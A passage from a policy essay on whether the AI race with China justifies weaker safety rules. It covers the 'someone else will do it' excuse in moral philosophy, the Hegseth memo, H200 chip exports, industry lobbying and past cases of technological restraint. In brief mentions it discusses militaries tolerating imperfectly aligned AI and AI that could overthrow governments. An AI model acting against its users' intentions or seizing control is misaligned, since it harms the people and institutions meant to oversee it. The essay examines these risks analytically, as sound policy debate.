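This supports Kaplan's side, because it is good evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision. Investors did not react badly, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although one day's trading so soon after a company's stock market debut is hard to interpret. The decision is also evidence against the idea that one developer's restraint is pointless, since Anthropic evidently expects six weeks of extra work to make its model safer.

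Critics can point out that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Amodei says it will last longer if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The 2023 promise would have required the company to wait until its safeguards were adequate, whatever its competitors did.

Amodei thinks a law could require more of all developers than one company can do alone. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

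## Whether "someone else will do it" is a moral excuse

Anthropic's founders defend their work by arguing that the world is safer with them at the frontier. Others who work on dangerous technology claim only that the work would go ahead without them, so they do no harm by taking part. Philosophers have argued about this excuse since the 1970s, often using the example of a chemist called George.

In his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams imagines a man named George who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find a job. The strain on the family is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has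 no scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be right.

### How much difference one person makes

The utilitarian answer counts an act's harm as the harm in the world with the act, minus the harm in the world without it. Derek Parfit defends this way of counting in *Reasons and Persons* with a story about a hundred trapped miners (Parfit, 1984). Four people must stand on a platform to raise the miners' lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If you leave, somebody else will take your place on the platform. If you credited yourself with a share of the hundred lives, you might stay and let the ten die. Parfit concludes that you should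 save the ten, because the miners will live either way.

The same subtraction can remove blame. Suppose a company asks an engineer to finish an AI model that will help criminals steal $100 million a year for ten years, until banks complete a planned replacement of their security systems. The harm she adds by accepting depends on what happens if she refuses:

| If she refuses | Thefts if she accepts | Thefts if she refuses | Harm she adds |
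|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good colleague finishes the model on the same day | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| A weaker colleague finishes a model that is 60 percent as useful to criminals | $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| An equally good colleague finishes it two years later | $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
| A keener colleague finishes a model that is 20 percent more useful to criminals | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | Minus $200 million |

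Her excuse works fully only when the replacement is complete. If it is partial or late, she has still done some harm, though less than the total. With the keener colleague as her replacement, she is in George's position and has a positive reason to accept. The figure for late replacement depends on the banks keeping to their timetable. If they would start work only once the thefts began, the delay would postpone the $1 billion of losses but not reduce them.

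She also can't be certain what her colleague will do. If she is 99 percent sure that an equally good replacement will finish the model, and otherwise nobody will, accepting adds an expected $10 million of harm. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. For example, a nuclear engineer shouldn't dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Likewise, researchers who think AI might cause a global catastrophe shouldn't treat a very probable replacement as a certain one.

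Filling a vacancy doesn't always fully make up for the loss either. If the new engineer comes from another AI company, that company has lost an engineer. When few people can do the work, one person's refusal may slow the field slightly even if her employer fills the post at once.

Discounting what others would have done anyway applies to good work too. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses replaceability to question whether working for a charity is the most ethical career. An AI safety researcher who says that others would have built the dangerous model anyway should also ask whether others would have done her safety research.

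### What Glover accepts and rejects

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse two years after Williams, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He begins by pointing out that it would cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber at Belsen, since somebody else will always be willing to do it. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

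Glover separates the excuse that someone else will do it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice one missing bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover replies that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. An engineer who says she is only one of several thousand at an AI company makes the same mistake as the bandits. But if another engineer would have done the same work in her place, Glover's reply doesn't apply to her.

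Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't defeat the excuse either. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, Glover points out that the question has to describe the act fully. It becomes "what if every qualified scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it?", and that would still make no difference.

His arguments about side effects are more successful. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for useful research, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues, and makes it easier to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who accepts the job intending to work slowly must keep up a deception for years, which could make him less honest elsewhere. These considerations apply more to most AI researchers than to George, because their skills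 are in demand and they can usually find other good jobs.

For a little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects may not be large enough to outweigh the need for the work. In such cases, Glover thinks people should accept the excuse but sometimes not publicise that they have done so. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, attributes this to the worry that people would use specious versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. The excuse is already public in AI, so a prominent researcher who repeats it should count its influence on other people among the effects of using it.

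### Integrity and complicity

Williams objects to subtracting what would have happened anyway, because doing so makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He calls this doctrine negative responsibility. It leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own acts.

His other example is Jim, a botanist who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Williams accepts that Jim could have prevented those deaths, but denies that Jim would make them happen by refusing. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", Williams writes, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". The same reply applies to an AI developer that says its competitors leave it no choice. It could stop,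 though it might lose a lot by doing so.

Williams also argues that George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and isn't just an unpleasant feeling to include in the calculation. If George sets that judgement aside whenever the calculation goes against it, he loses touch with his own moral convictions, and in that sense loses his integrity.

Glover answers that people can reconsider a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at an animal experiment, think about its medical value and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. He also objects to keeping a clear conscience when other people suffer for it. If Jim refuses because he can't bring himself to shoot, Glover sees an admirable trait that influences him too strongly. If Jim explains that he has read Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more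 people will die, Glover thinks he is being self-indulgent.

The objection is more convincing for George than for Jim. The villagers are begging Jim to accept, and he knows exactly whom he would save. George has only an older colleague's prediction that the rival candidate would be more zealous, and he would have to spend years on work he opposes. AI researchers are usually closer to George's position, since they have to predict what a replacement would do and how much harm would follow.

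A related objection is that George would be complicit, meaning that he would share responsibility for a wrong that others commit. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) that nobody can be implicated in a wrong without making a difference to it, because an accomplice must contribute causally to what the main wrongdoer does. A replaceable person can still meet this condition, because a person can contribute to an outcome without being indispensable to it. The engineer who finished the model helped to bring about the thefts, even if a colleague was waiting to do the same.

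So her decision may have left the world no worse, because someone else would have taken her place, but she still has to answer for what she helped to do. People may also give some weight to replaceability when they judge responsibility. The model in Wu and Gerstenberg's *If not me, then who* (2024) predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder it would have been to replace them.

Gardner also offers a reason that a consequentialist can accept for concentrating on one's own conduct. He thinks everyone should care about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them, but people are usually better placed to prevent their own. The engineer can decide not to finish the model, but she can only guess what her colleague will do.

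### When everyone uses the excuse

The excuse can be true for each person and still lead to a disaster that they could have avoided together. Parfit imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He would have died without either one of the shots, so if we judge each act only by the difference it made, neither person harmed him. In 1984 he avoided the absurd conclusion that neither did wrong by adding the principle that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On that principle, if two companies each release a model capable of causing the same disaster, neither can excuse its release by citing the other's.

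Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that consequentialists never need the additional principle. They should consider what each person had reason to expect when deciding. If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill and acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because the agreement made the other more likely to fire.

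The draft also deals with people who merely expect others to go ahead. Parfit says each person should hold back if doing so alone couldn't make things worse and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too. If holding back alone could make things worse, each person has to estimate how likely the others are to join in.

If a developer's participation really makes no difference, as the no-difference excuse claims, its withdrawal can't make things worse, so a small chance that its rivals will also stop is a reason to withdraw. To justify continuing, the developer has to argue that withdrawing would do some harm, such as losing benefits or leaving a more dangerous set of companies in the lead. It then needs evidence of that harm, and can't rely only on the claim that others would replace it.

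The prediction that someone else will do it can also come true because people believe it. Suppose there are five engineers who could build a dangerous model, and each will refuse if she thinks the other four will, but accept otherwise. If each assumes that someone else will accept, all five accept. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this objection to companies that might mistreat emulations of human brains because their competitors would. It calls the reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that act on it create the competition they fear. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, applies the point to AI policy in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI* (Sharpe, 2025), arguing that treating a moratorium as unrealistic makes it less realistic.

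But one person who would build the model regardless is enough to make the prediction true. George's rival, for example, wants the weapons job whatever George believes. The objection therefore applies to a group whose members are waiting for one another, but not when at least one capable competitor is determined to go ahead.

### Hinton and other AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, after working there part-time for a decade. Soon afterwards he offered "the normal excuse" for his work on AI, that someone else would have done it. Fortune reports that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. CNN reports that he said he left to speak freely about the risks, not to criticise the company.

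Someone else would probably have done Hinton's work, but later. Several researchers independently worked out versions of the main method for training neural networks, so somebody would likely have found it without him. But Hinton also kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had lost interest, and others might have taken years longer to show what the networks could do.

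Hinton may not need the excuse for his early research. On Parfit's later view, people should act on what they have reason to believe at the time, and a researcher in the 1980s had little reason to expect that neural networks would soon become dangerous. Someone who joins a frontier laboratory today has heard the warnings, including Hinton's. His departure also fits Glover's exception for famous people. Glover thought most scientists' refusals would attract little notice, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously.

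Some AI researchers now use the version of the argument in which the rival is worse to argue for continuing development. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) says that developers with more benign intentions shouldn't hold back too much, so that they can counterbalance less well-intentioned projects. It credits the argument to Goertzel and Montes, and compares the dilemma to that of the American scientists who built the atomic bomb because they knew Nazi Germany was pursuing one, though it regards advanced AI as a potentially massive boon.

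The comparison shows how easily people can continue work after the reason for it has gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The argument also depends on developers judging their own intentions accurately. In George's case, Williams tells us that the rival is more zealous. Real developers may each believe that they are the careful one, and they can't all be right.

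Some of the safety researchers who broke with Anthropic in 2026 blamed it for bringing the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. If they are right, Anthropic did more than replace work that another company would have done.

### Whether a government has a better excuse

Unlike George, a government has a duty to protect its citizens, who may suffer if it keeps its conscience clear by giving up a weapon that a rival keeps. Glover describes a state in a balance of terror that disarms without considering how others will respond, and is destroyed. Commenting on Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar comparison with AI. He favours international agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, but opposes NATO destroying all its weapons at once and exposing itself to extortion by Russia and China.

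The duty to protect citizens is a good reason not to renounce a technology they need for their defence. But it differs from the excuse that restraint makes no difference, because the argument here is that restraint would leave citizens worse off. It also applies only to what protects them. Glover mentions people who defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa by arguing that another country would sell the arms instead. If such a sale only earns money, the duty to protect citizens does little to strengthen that excuse.

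The no-difference excuse is usually weaker for a government than for an employee, because a company can often hire another engineer but nobody can replace the US government. Shulman points out that the US and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from recklessly building AI that might overthrow them, if they took the danger seriously enough. They can also negotiate with each other, so they are partly responsible for what others do. Williams dismissed the precedent George might set because George's position wasn't public enough, but other countries do pay attention to what a leading AI power permits.

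Citizens also need protection from accidents at home. A government that says it must stay ahead because its rivals would be careless is claiming George's justification, that he would do the work with more restraint than whoever took his place. That justification holds only if he really does show more restraint. The government therefore needs some way to ensure that its own developers are more careful than foreign ones, which is a reason for binding safety rules.

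## The charge that the argument is used to discount safety

Critics say that American officials and companies use the race argument to excuse themselves from precautions. Yet if the United States must lead because its rivals would be careless, it ought to take more care than they do. Abiri makes the charge at greatest length and sums up the attitude he objects to as "win first, tidy up later".

He defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the belief that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than any near-term reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Few officials would go that far. Vance said he had not abandoned all safety concerns, and Trump's Action Plan tightened the screening of synthetic DNA. The definition fits better when officials attack a particular rule, as when the White House repealed Biden's reporting requirement without estimating how much time the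 reports took.

### What the sacrifice has to deliver

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes strategic sense only on three assumptions:

- **A lasting lead.** A country must be able to turn a burst of speed into a gap that rivals can't quickly close. Supporters of this view point to the cost of data centres, controls on chip exports and the trouble customers would have in switching to another country's models.
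- **Rules that slow innovation a lot.** Licensing, testing and disclosure must cause so much delay that removing them speeds up development noticeably. Abiri confusingly calls this the "low drag" assumption, although it means that rules cause a lot of drag.
- **A net gain in security.** Reaching the frontier first must protect a country more than hasty, lightly governed deployment endangers it.

He thinks all three assumptions are false. The bargain needs all of them to be true. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34 percent.

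But a lead might not have to last long. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if a single year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure, set dominant standards or make a breakthrough in defence.

Abiri's title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, refers to rivals who drop their safeguards because of each other and all become less safe. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient rules may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage. He admits that his evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its leaders deliberate in private.

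Abiri says that companies use the argument to avoid oversight, but that many policymakers who make it genuinely want security and may be misled by "zero-sum bias", the tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

### How a safety rule fails the test in advance

An ordinary cost-benefit test multiplies each possible harm by its probability. Arbel and Tokson complain that people who talk of a race skip this step and treat the modest benefits of leading as "categorical imperatives". People who reason this way count a possible loss of the lead as certain and decisive, but ignore a safety risk until someone proves it.

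Suppose a testing rule would cut the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would also delay American developers by a month, with a 2 percent chance that the delay loses the lead to China at a cost of $3 trillion. With these invented figures, officials could evaluate the rule in four ways:

| How officials count the two risks | Benefit of the rule | Cost of the rule | Decision |
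|---|---|---|---|
| Both in proportion to their probability | $100 billion | $60 billion | Adopt |
| Loss of the lead as certain | $100 billion | $3 trillion | Reject |
| Disaster as zero until proved | Nothing | $60 billion | Reject |
| Loss as certain and disaster as zero | Nothing | $3 trillion | Reject |

In the last row, any rule fails if someone can say that it causes a little delay, whether it is a short disclosure form or a year-long freeze. Trump came close to this position in September 2026, when he treated winning as decisive and the dangers as imaginary.

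Asking for evidence of danger is reasonable. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence. Critics complain that officials rarely ask for similar evidence that a rule would mean losing the lead. There may also be no conclusive proof of a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens.

Google makes the reverse accusation. In its submission for the Action Plan, which Abiri quotes, the company complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" while often ignoring the harm bad regulation does. Regulators can make that mistake too. One who treats disaster as certain and a lead in AI as worthless would approve any rule that might help, however much it slowed development.

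Supporters of speed can also give good reasons for valuing the lead highly. If Chris Brose is right that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, $3 trillion could be far too low. At $10 trillion, the expected cost of the rule rises to $200 billion, and rejecting the rule is the right decision. But raising the estimated size of the loss doesn't make it more likely, and someone still has to estimate the probability that the rule would cause it.

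### The Hegseth memo

Critics often illustrate the charge with a sentence by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In a January 9, 2026, strategy memo for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, he told senior officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Arbel and Tokson quote this with "[between humans and AI]" added after "alignment". On that reading, Hegseth is telling the armed forces to tolerate AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. But he never defines "alignment". Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with other policies, and the surrounding paragraph is about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools. He may have meant that officials shouldn't wait until every office agrees. The sentence is too ambiguous to prove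 the charge by itself.

The rest of the memo is better evidence. Hegseth wants officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

Hegseth orders monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy AI. He also asks for measures of how much people use the systems, how the systems affect missions and how objective the models are. In the unclassified memo, he doesn't ask for comparable figures on accidents, errors or near misses. Senior officials will therefore hear about delays every month, but may learn about problems caused by haste only after something has gone badly wrong.

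*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memo, criticizes it for presenting oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off and for turning governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". According to the commentary, Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate. His wording could also have a milder meaning, that he wants to remove whatever delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles.

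People can die because of delays in a war, and an army that waits for perfect tools may have to fight without them. Hegseth is also writing mainly about using AI, often models already on sale to the public, rather than training more dangerous ones. But the right balance between speed and safety depends on the use. His projects range from giving three million personnel access to commercial models to using AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An error in a meeting summary is much less serious than an error about a target, but the memo gives the same general instruction for both.

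Trump extended the policy to intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026, in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum that replaced a Biden-era one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

However, the Pentagon has been willing to give up some access to advanced AI to keep control over how it uses the technology. Hegseth's memo requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The department could do without one supplier because it had several, but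 this is still the kind of trade that its critics want it to consider for safety.

### Selling chips to China

Another charge is that the administration cites the AI race to oppose safety rules but disregards it when American companies want to sell to China. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. Three days later, he signed the order against state AI laws, which said that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

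Similarly, Hegseth's memo of January 9 listed computing among America's "core asymmetric advantages", but on January 13 the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules for the H200 and similar chips. Its default had been to refuse licences to sell them to China, but it would now judge each application separately.

The results became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. Officials approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

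EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals were granted between December 2025 and May 2026. They included 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent and their subsidiaries, and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added to the list only after their licences were approved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

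People who fully accept the race argument also oppose the sales. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were around four times as capable as China's best. Six days before Trump's announcement, he asked the administration not to allow sales of H200-class chips and warned that allowing them could be "strategic folly".

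If officials think America's lead is so small that a reporting duty could end it, they should be more alarmed by the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China. A lead that can survive those sales can probably survive some reporting as well.

The administration defends controlled H200 sales on strategic grounds, and Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The theory is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building their software around them, which deprives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of customers and slows their progress. Someone who believes this can consistently support both chip sales and light safety rules, since both are meant to keep America ahead.

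The conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) and the related tariff also limit what the United States concedes. Sellers must show that the exports won't leave American customers short of chips, buyers must have screening procedures, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the country "isn't opening the floodgates". The firm thought the new policy was probably meant to improve Trump's bargaining position before talks with China.

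Some of the official reasons for easing limits on H200 chip exports to China have little to do with the AI race. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump saying that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Those aims are legitimate, but a president who accepts some help to China's AI industry for the sake of jobs is weighing the American lead against other interests, as advocates of safety rules want to do.

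Chhabra answers the strategic defence by arguing that China buys foreign technology only until it can replace it, so American chips would fill its gaps while it built up its own industry. Beijing's behaviour gives him some support. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by January 2026 David Sacks was saying China was "rejecting" the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them.

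Beijing's restrictions weaken the case for the sales, because a country that limits its purchases won't become very dependent. But the restrictions also mean China gained much less computing power than the approvals suggest. Even if the sales were a mistake, the race argument could still be sound, because the inconsistency is better evidence of how much officials value the lead than of how much it is worth.

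### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies began to emphasise competition with China as the prospect of regulation grew. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how leading laboratories and their investors went from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of a zero-sum contest between nations in about two years. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman presented Google as the rival to beat. By 2024 he was writing about China in the Washington Post and calling for huge investment in infrastructure. Werner thinks the China framing helps companies resist unwanted regulation and is almost the only way to win bipartisan support for government funding.

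Technology companies had already used the argument against other rules. Abiri cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Senate testimony in 2018, which warned that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". That warning was a response to antitrust policy, not to the dangers of AI. Anthropic also used the framing in its submission for the 2025 Action Plan, which supported strengthening "America's dominance" and urged the government to remove regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment.

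Arbel and Tokson found appeals to a race with China in the 2025 campaign to stop states regulating AI. The leader of a technology trade group called a ten-year moratorium on state regulation "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race gives laboratories "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

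The industry then put much more money into elections. Leading the Future, the group that attacked New York's RAISE Act, opposes strict regulation. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

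Someone with a stake in a policy can still be right about it. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, lobbied for months for permission to do so. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors can't get those chips. The two companies' interests conflict, but that doesn't show which policy is better. Werner criticises the laboratories' rhetoric, but she thinks Altman and Amodei sincerely believe in the danger of an adversary winning, and she shares their view that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead.

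Safety claims can be self-serving as well. Werner notes that specific regulations can entrench established companies, especially if those companies help draft them, and Sacks suspects Anthropic of this. One way to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether it accepts losses for what it says. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and lost customers as a result. That suggests its fear of China is genuine, but outsiders still have to check whether the policies it recommends would work.

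### Conservative critics and public opinion

Some conservatives want to beat China and think weak rules will make this harder. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that China can order its people to use AI while the United States has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. If Americans don't trust AI, she argues, they won't use it, and the country will miss much of its economic value.

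Dorsey accepts that a patchwork of state laws might hinder innovation, but she wants Congress to pass federal standards before it preempts conflicting state laws. She argues that preempting them first would leave families without protection from harms such as chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. Cruz treats the internet as a model, but Dorsey sees it as a warning because Section 230 left social media companies largely unaccountable. Heritage later published Swanson's case for worrying less about safety and speeding up, so conservatives disagree about this even within one think tank.

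Her evidence about trust is suggestive. In one survey she cites, 81 percent said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. But people don't always do what they tell pollsters, and many use products they distrust. The Chinese figure is also in some tension with her emphasis on compulsion, since people who already like AI don't need to be ordered to use it.

Dorsey also reports a poll on a late-2025 plan to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Respondents opposed the plan by 57 percent to 19, and 90 percent wanted Congress to prioritise protecting children from chatbots over advancing and subsidising the AI industry. She doesn't name the pollster. The questions also make caution easy to choose, because few people would rank subsidies above children's safety. Someone might also oppose putting AI policy in a defence bill but support it as a separate law.

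In 2025, Gallup asked more directly about speed and found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. Some might answer differently if they believed that slower development would put China ahead, as supporters of light rules say it would.

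## Would others go ahead if one country held back?

Whether slower American development would put China ahead depends partly on what China would do in the meantime. According to Premise 1, China and everyone else would carry on. People have made the same prediction about other technologies, and in some cases we now know what the rivals did.

### Five earlier decisions

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US government had to decide whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite every country to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. On January 31, 1950, President Truman discussed the question with three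 senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the officials said yes, he said the United States had no choice.

Truman was right that the Russians would build a hydrogen bomb. They had been working on one since the late 1940s, spurred partly by spies' reports of American research, and they tested a full two-stage design in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. But Truman didn't ask how dangerous it would be to go second. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950, while the Soviet Union had a handful. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could have waited without much risk.

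The nuclear-powered bomber was a very different case. The United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build an aircraft that could stay up for days on the heat of a reactor. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. President Kennedy cancelled the American project in March 1961 because the prospect of a useful aircraft still looked very remote. The Soviets put a reactor in a bomber that year, but it never powered the plane, and they gave up too. Others were trying, but a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew was too heavy for anyone to benefit from it.

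Other countries went ahead with supersonic airliners after the United States stopped, but the harm that supporters of Boeing's design had predicted did not follow. They had warned that the United States would lose its leadership in aviation to Europe and the Soviet Union. The Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding in March 1971, after a campaign about cost, noise and damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France continued with Concorde, which entered service in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines and the two governments never recovered their development costs. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Meanwhile, Boeing sold subsonic jets to most of the world's airlines.

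The most worrying precedent is biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them and partly because he didn't want poorer countries to copy a cheap means of mass killing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon. He changed his mind only in 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found no weapons work.

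A rival can sign an agreement and still go ahead, perhaps because it assumes that everyone else is cheating. Yet few people now think Nixon was wrong to give up biological weapons. The United States could deter a biological attack with other weapons, so it didn't need to match the Soviet programme. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no such substitute.

Biologists have held back together before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Researchers in several countries complied. The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to resume. It worked among a few hundred scientists who mostly depended on public grants, which governments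 could withhold from anyone who broke the rules. It did not bind the Soviet military, which was starting to use the same methods to develop biological weapons.

### How far the cases resemble AI

Grace adds many more examples in her 2022 essay. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although no treaty forced governments to take similar positions and she thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She also points out that people can be slow to act on strong incentives. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

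Her list also contains cases that support the race argument, such as fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by breaking up rock. France banned it in 2011, but the United States went ahead, became the world's largest producer of both fuels, and made a great deal of money.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a technology they could have gained a lot from because they worried it would harm others. By that test, the nuclear bomber hardly counts, since there was little to gain, and Nixon's decision counts only in part. The pause on DNA experiments fits better, because the scientists gave up a head start in a promising field to protect the public, though they were also protecting themselves, since they would have been the first infected by anything that escaped. A handful of famous cases can show that rivals don't always go ahead,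 but it can't show how often they do.

AI is also harder to hold back than most of these technologies. A country that knew hydrogen bombs worked still had to build the factories to make them, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines. AI could also be enormously profitable. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, reported that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on data centres and other investment this year. Gene-splicing turned out to be very profitable too, and scientists in that field accepted a short pause with conditions for resuming, not a permanent ban. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for delaying AI temporarily than for renouncing it.

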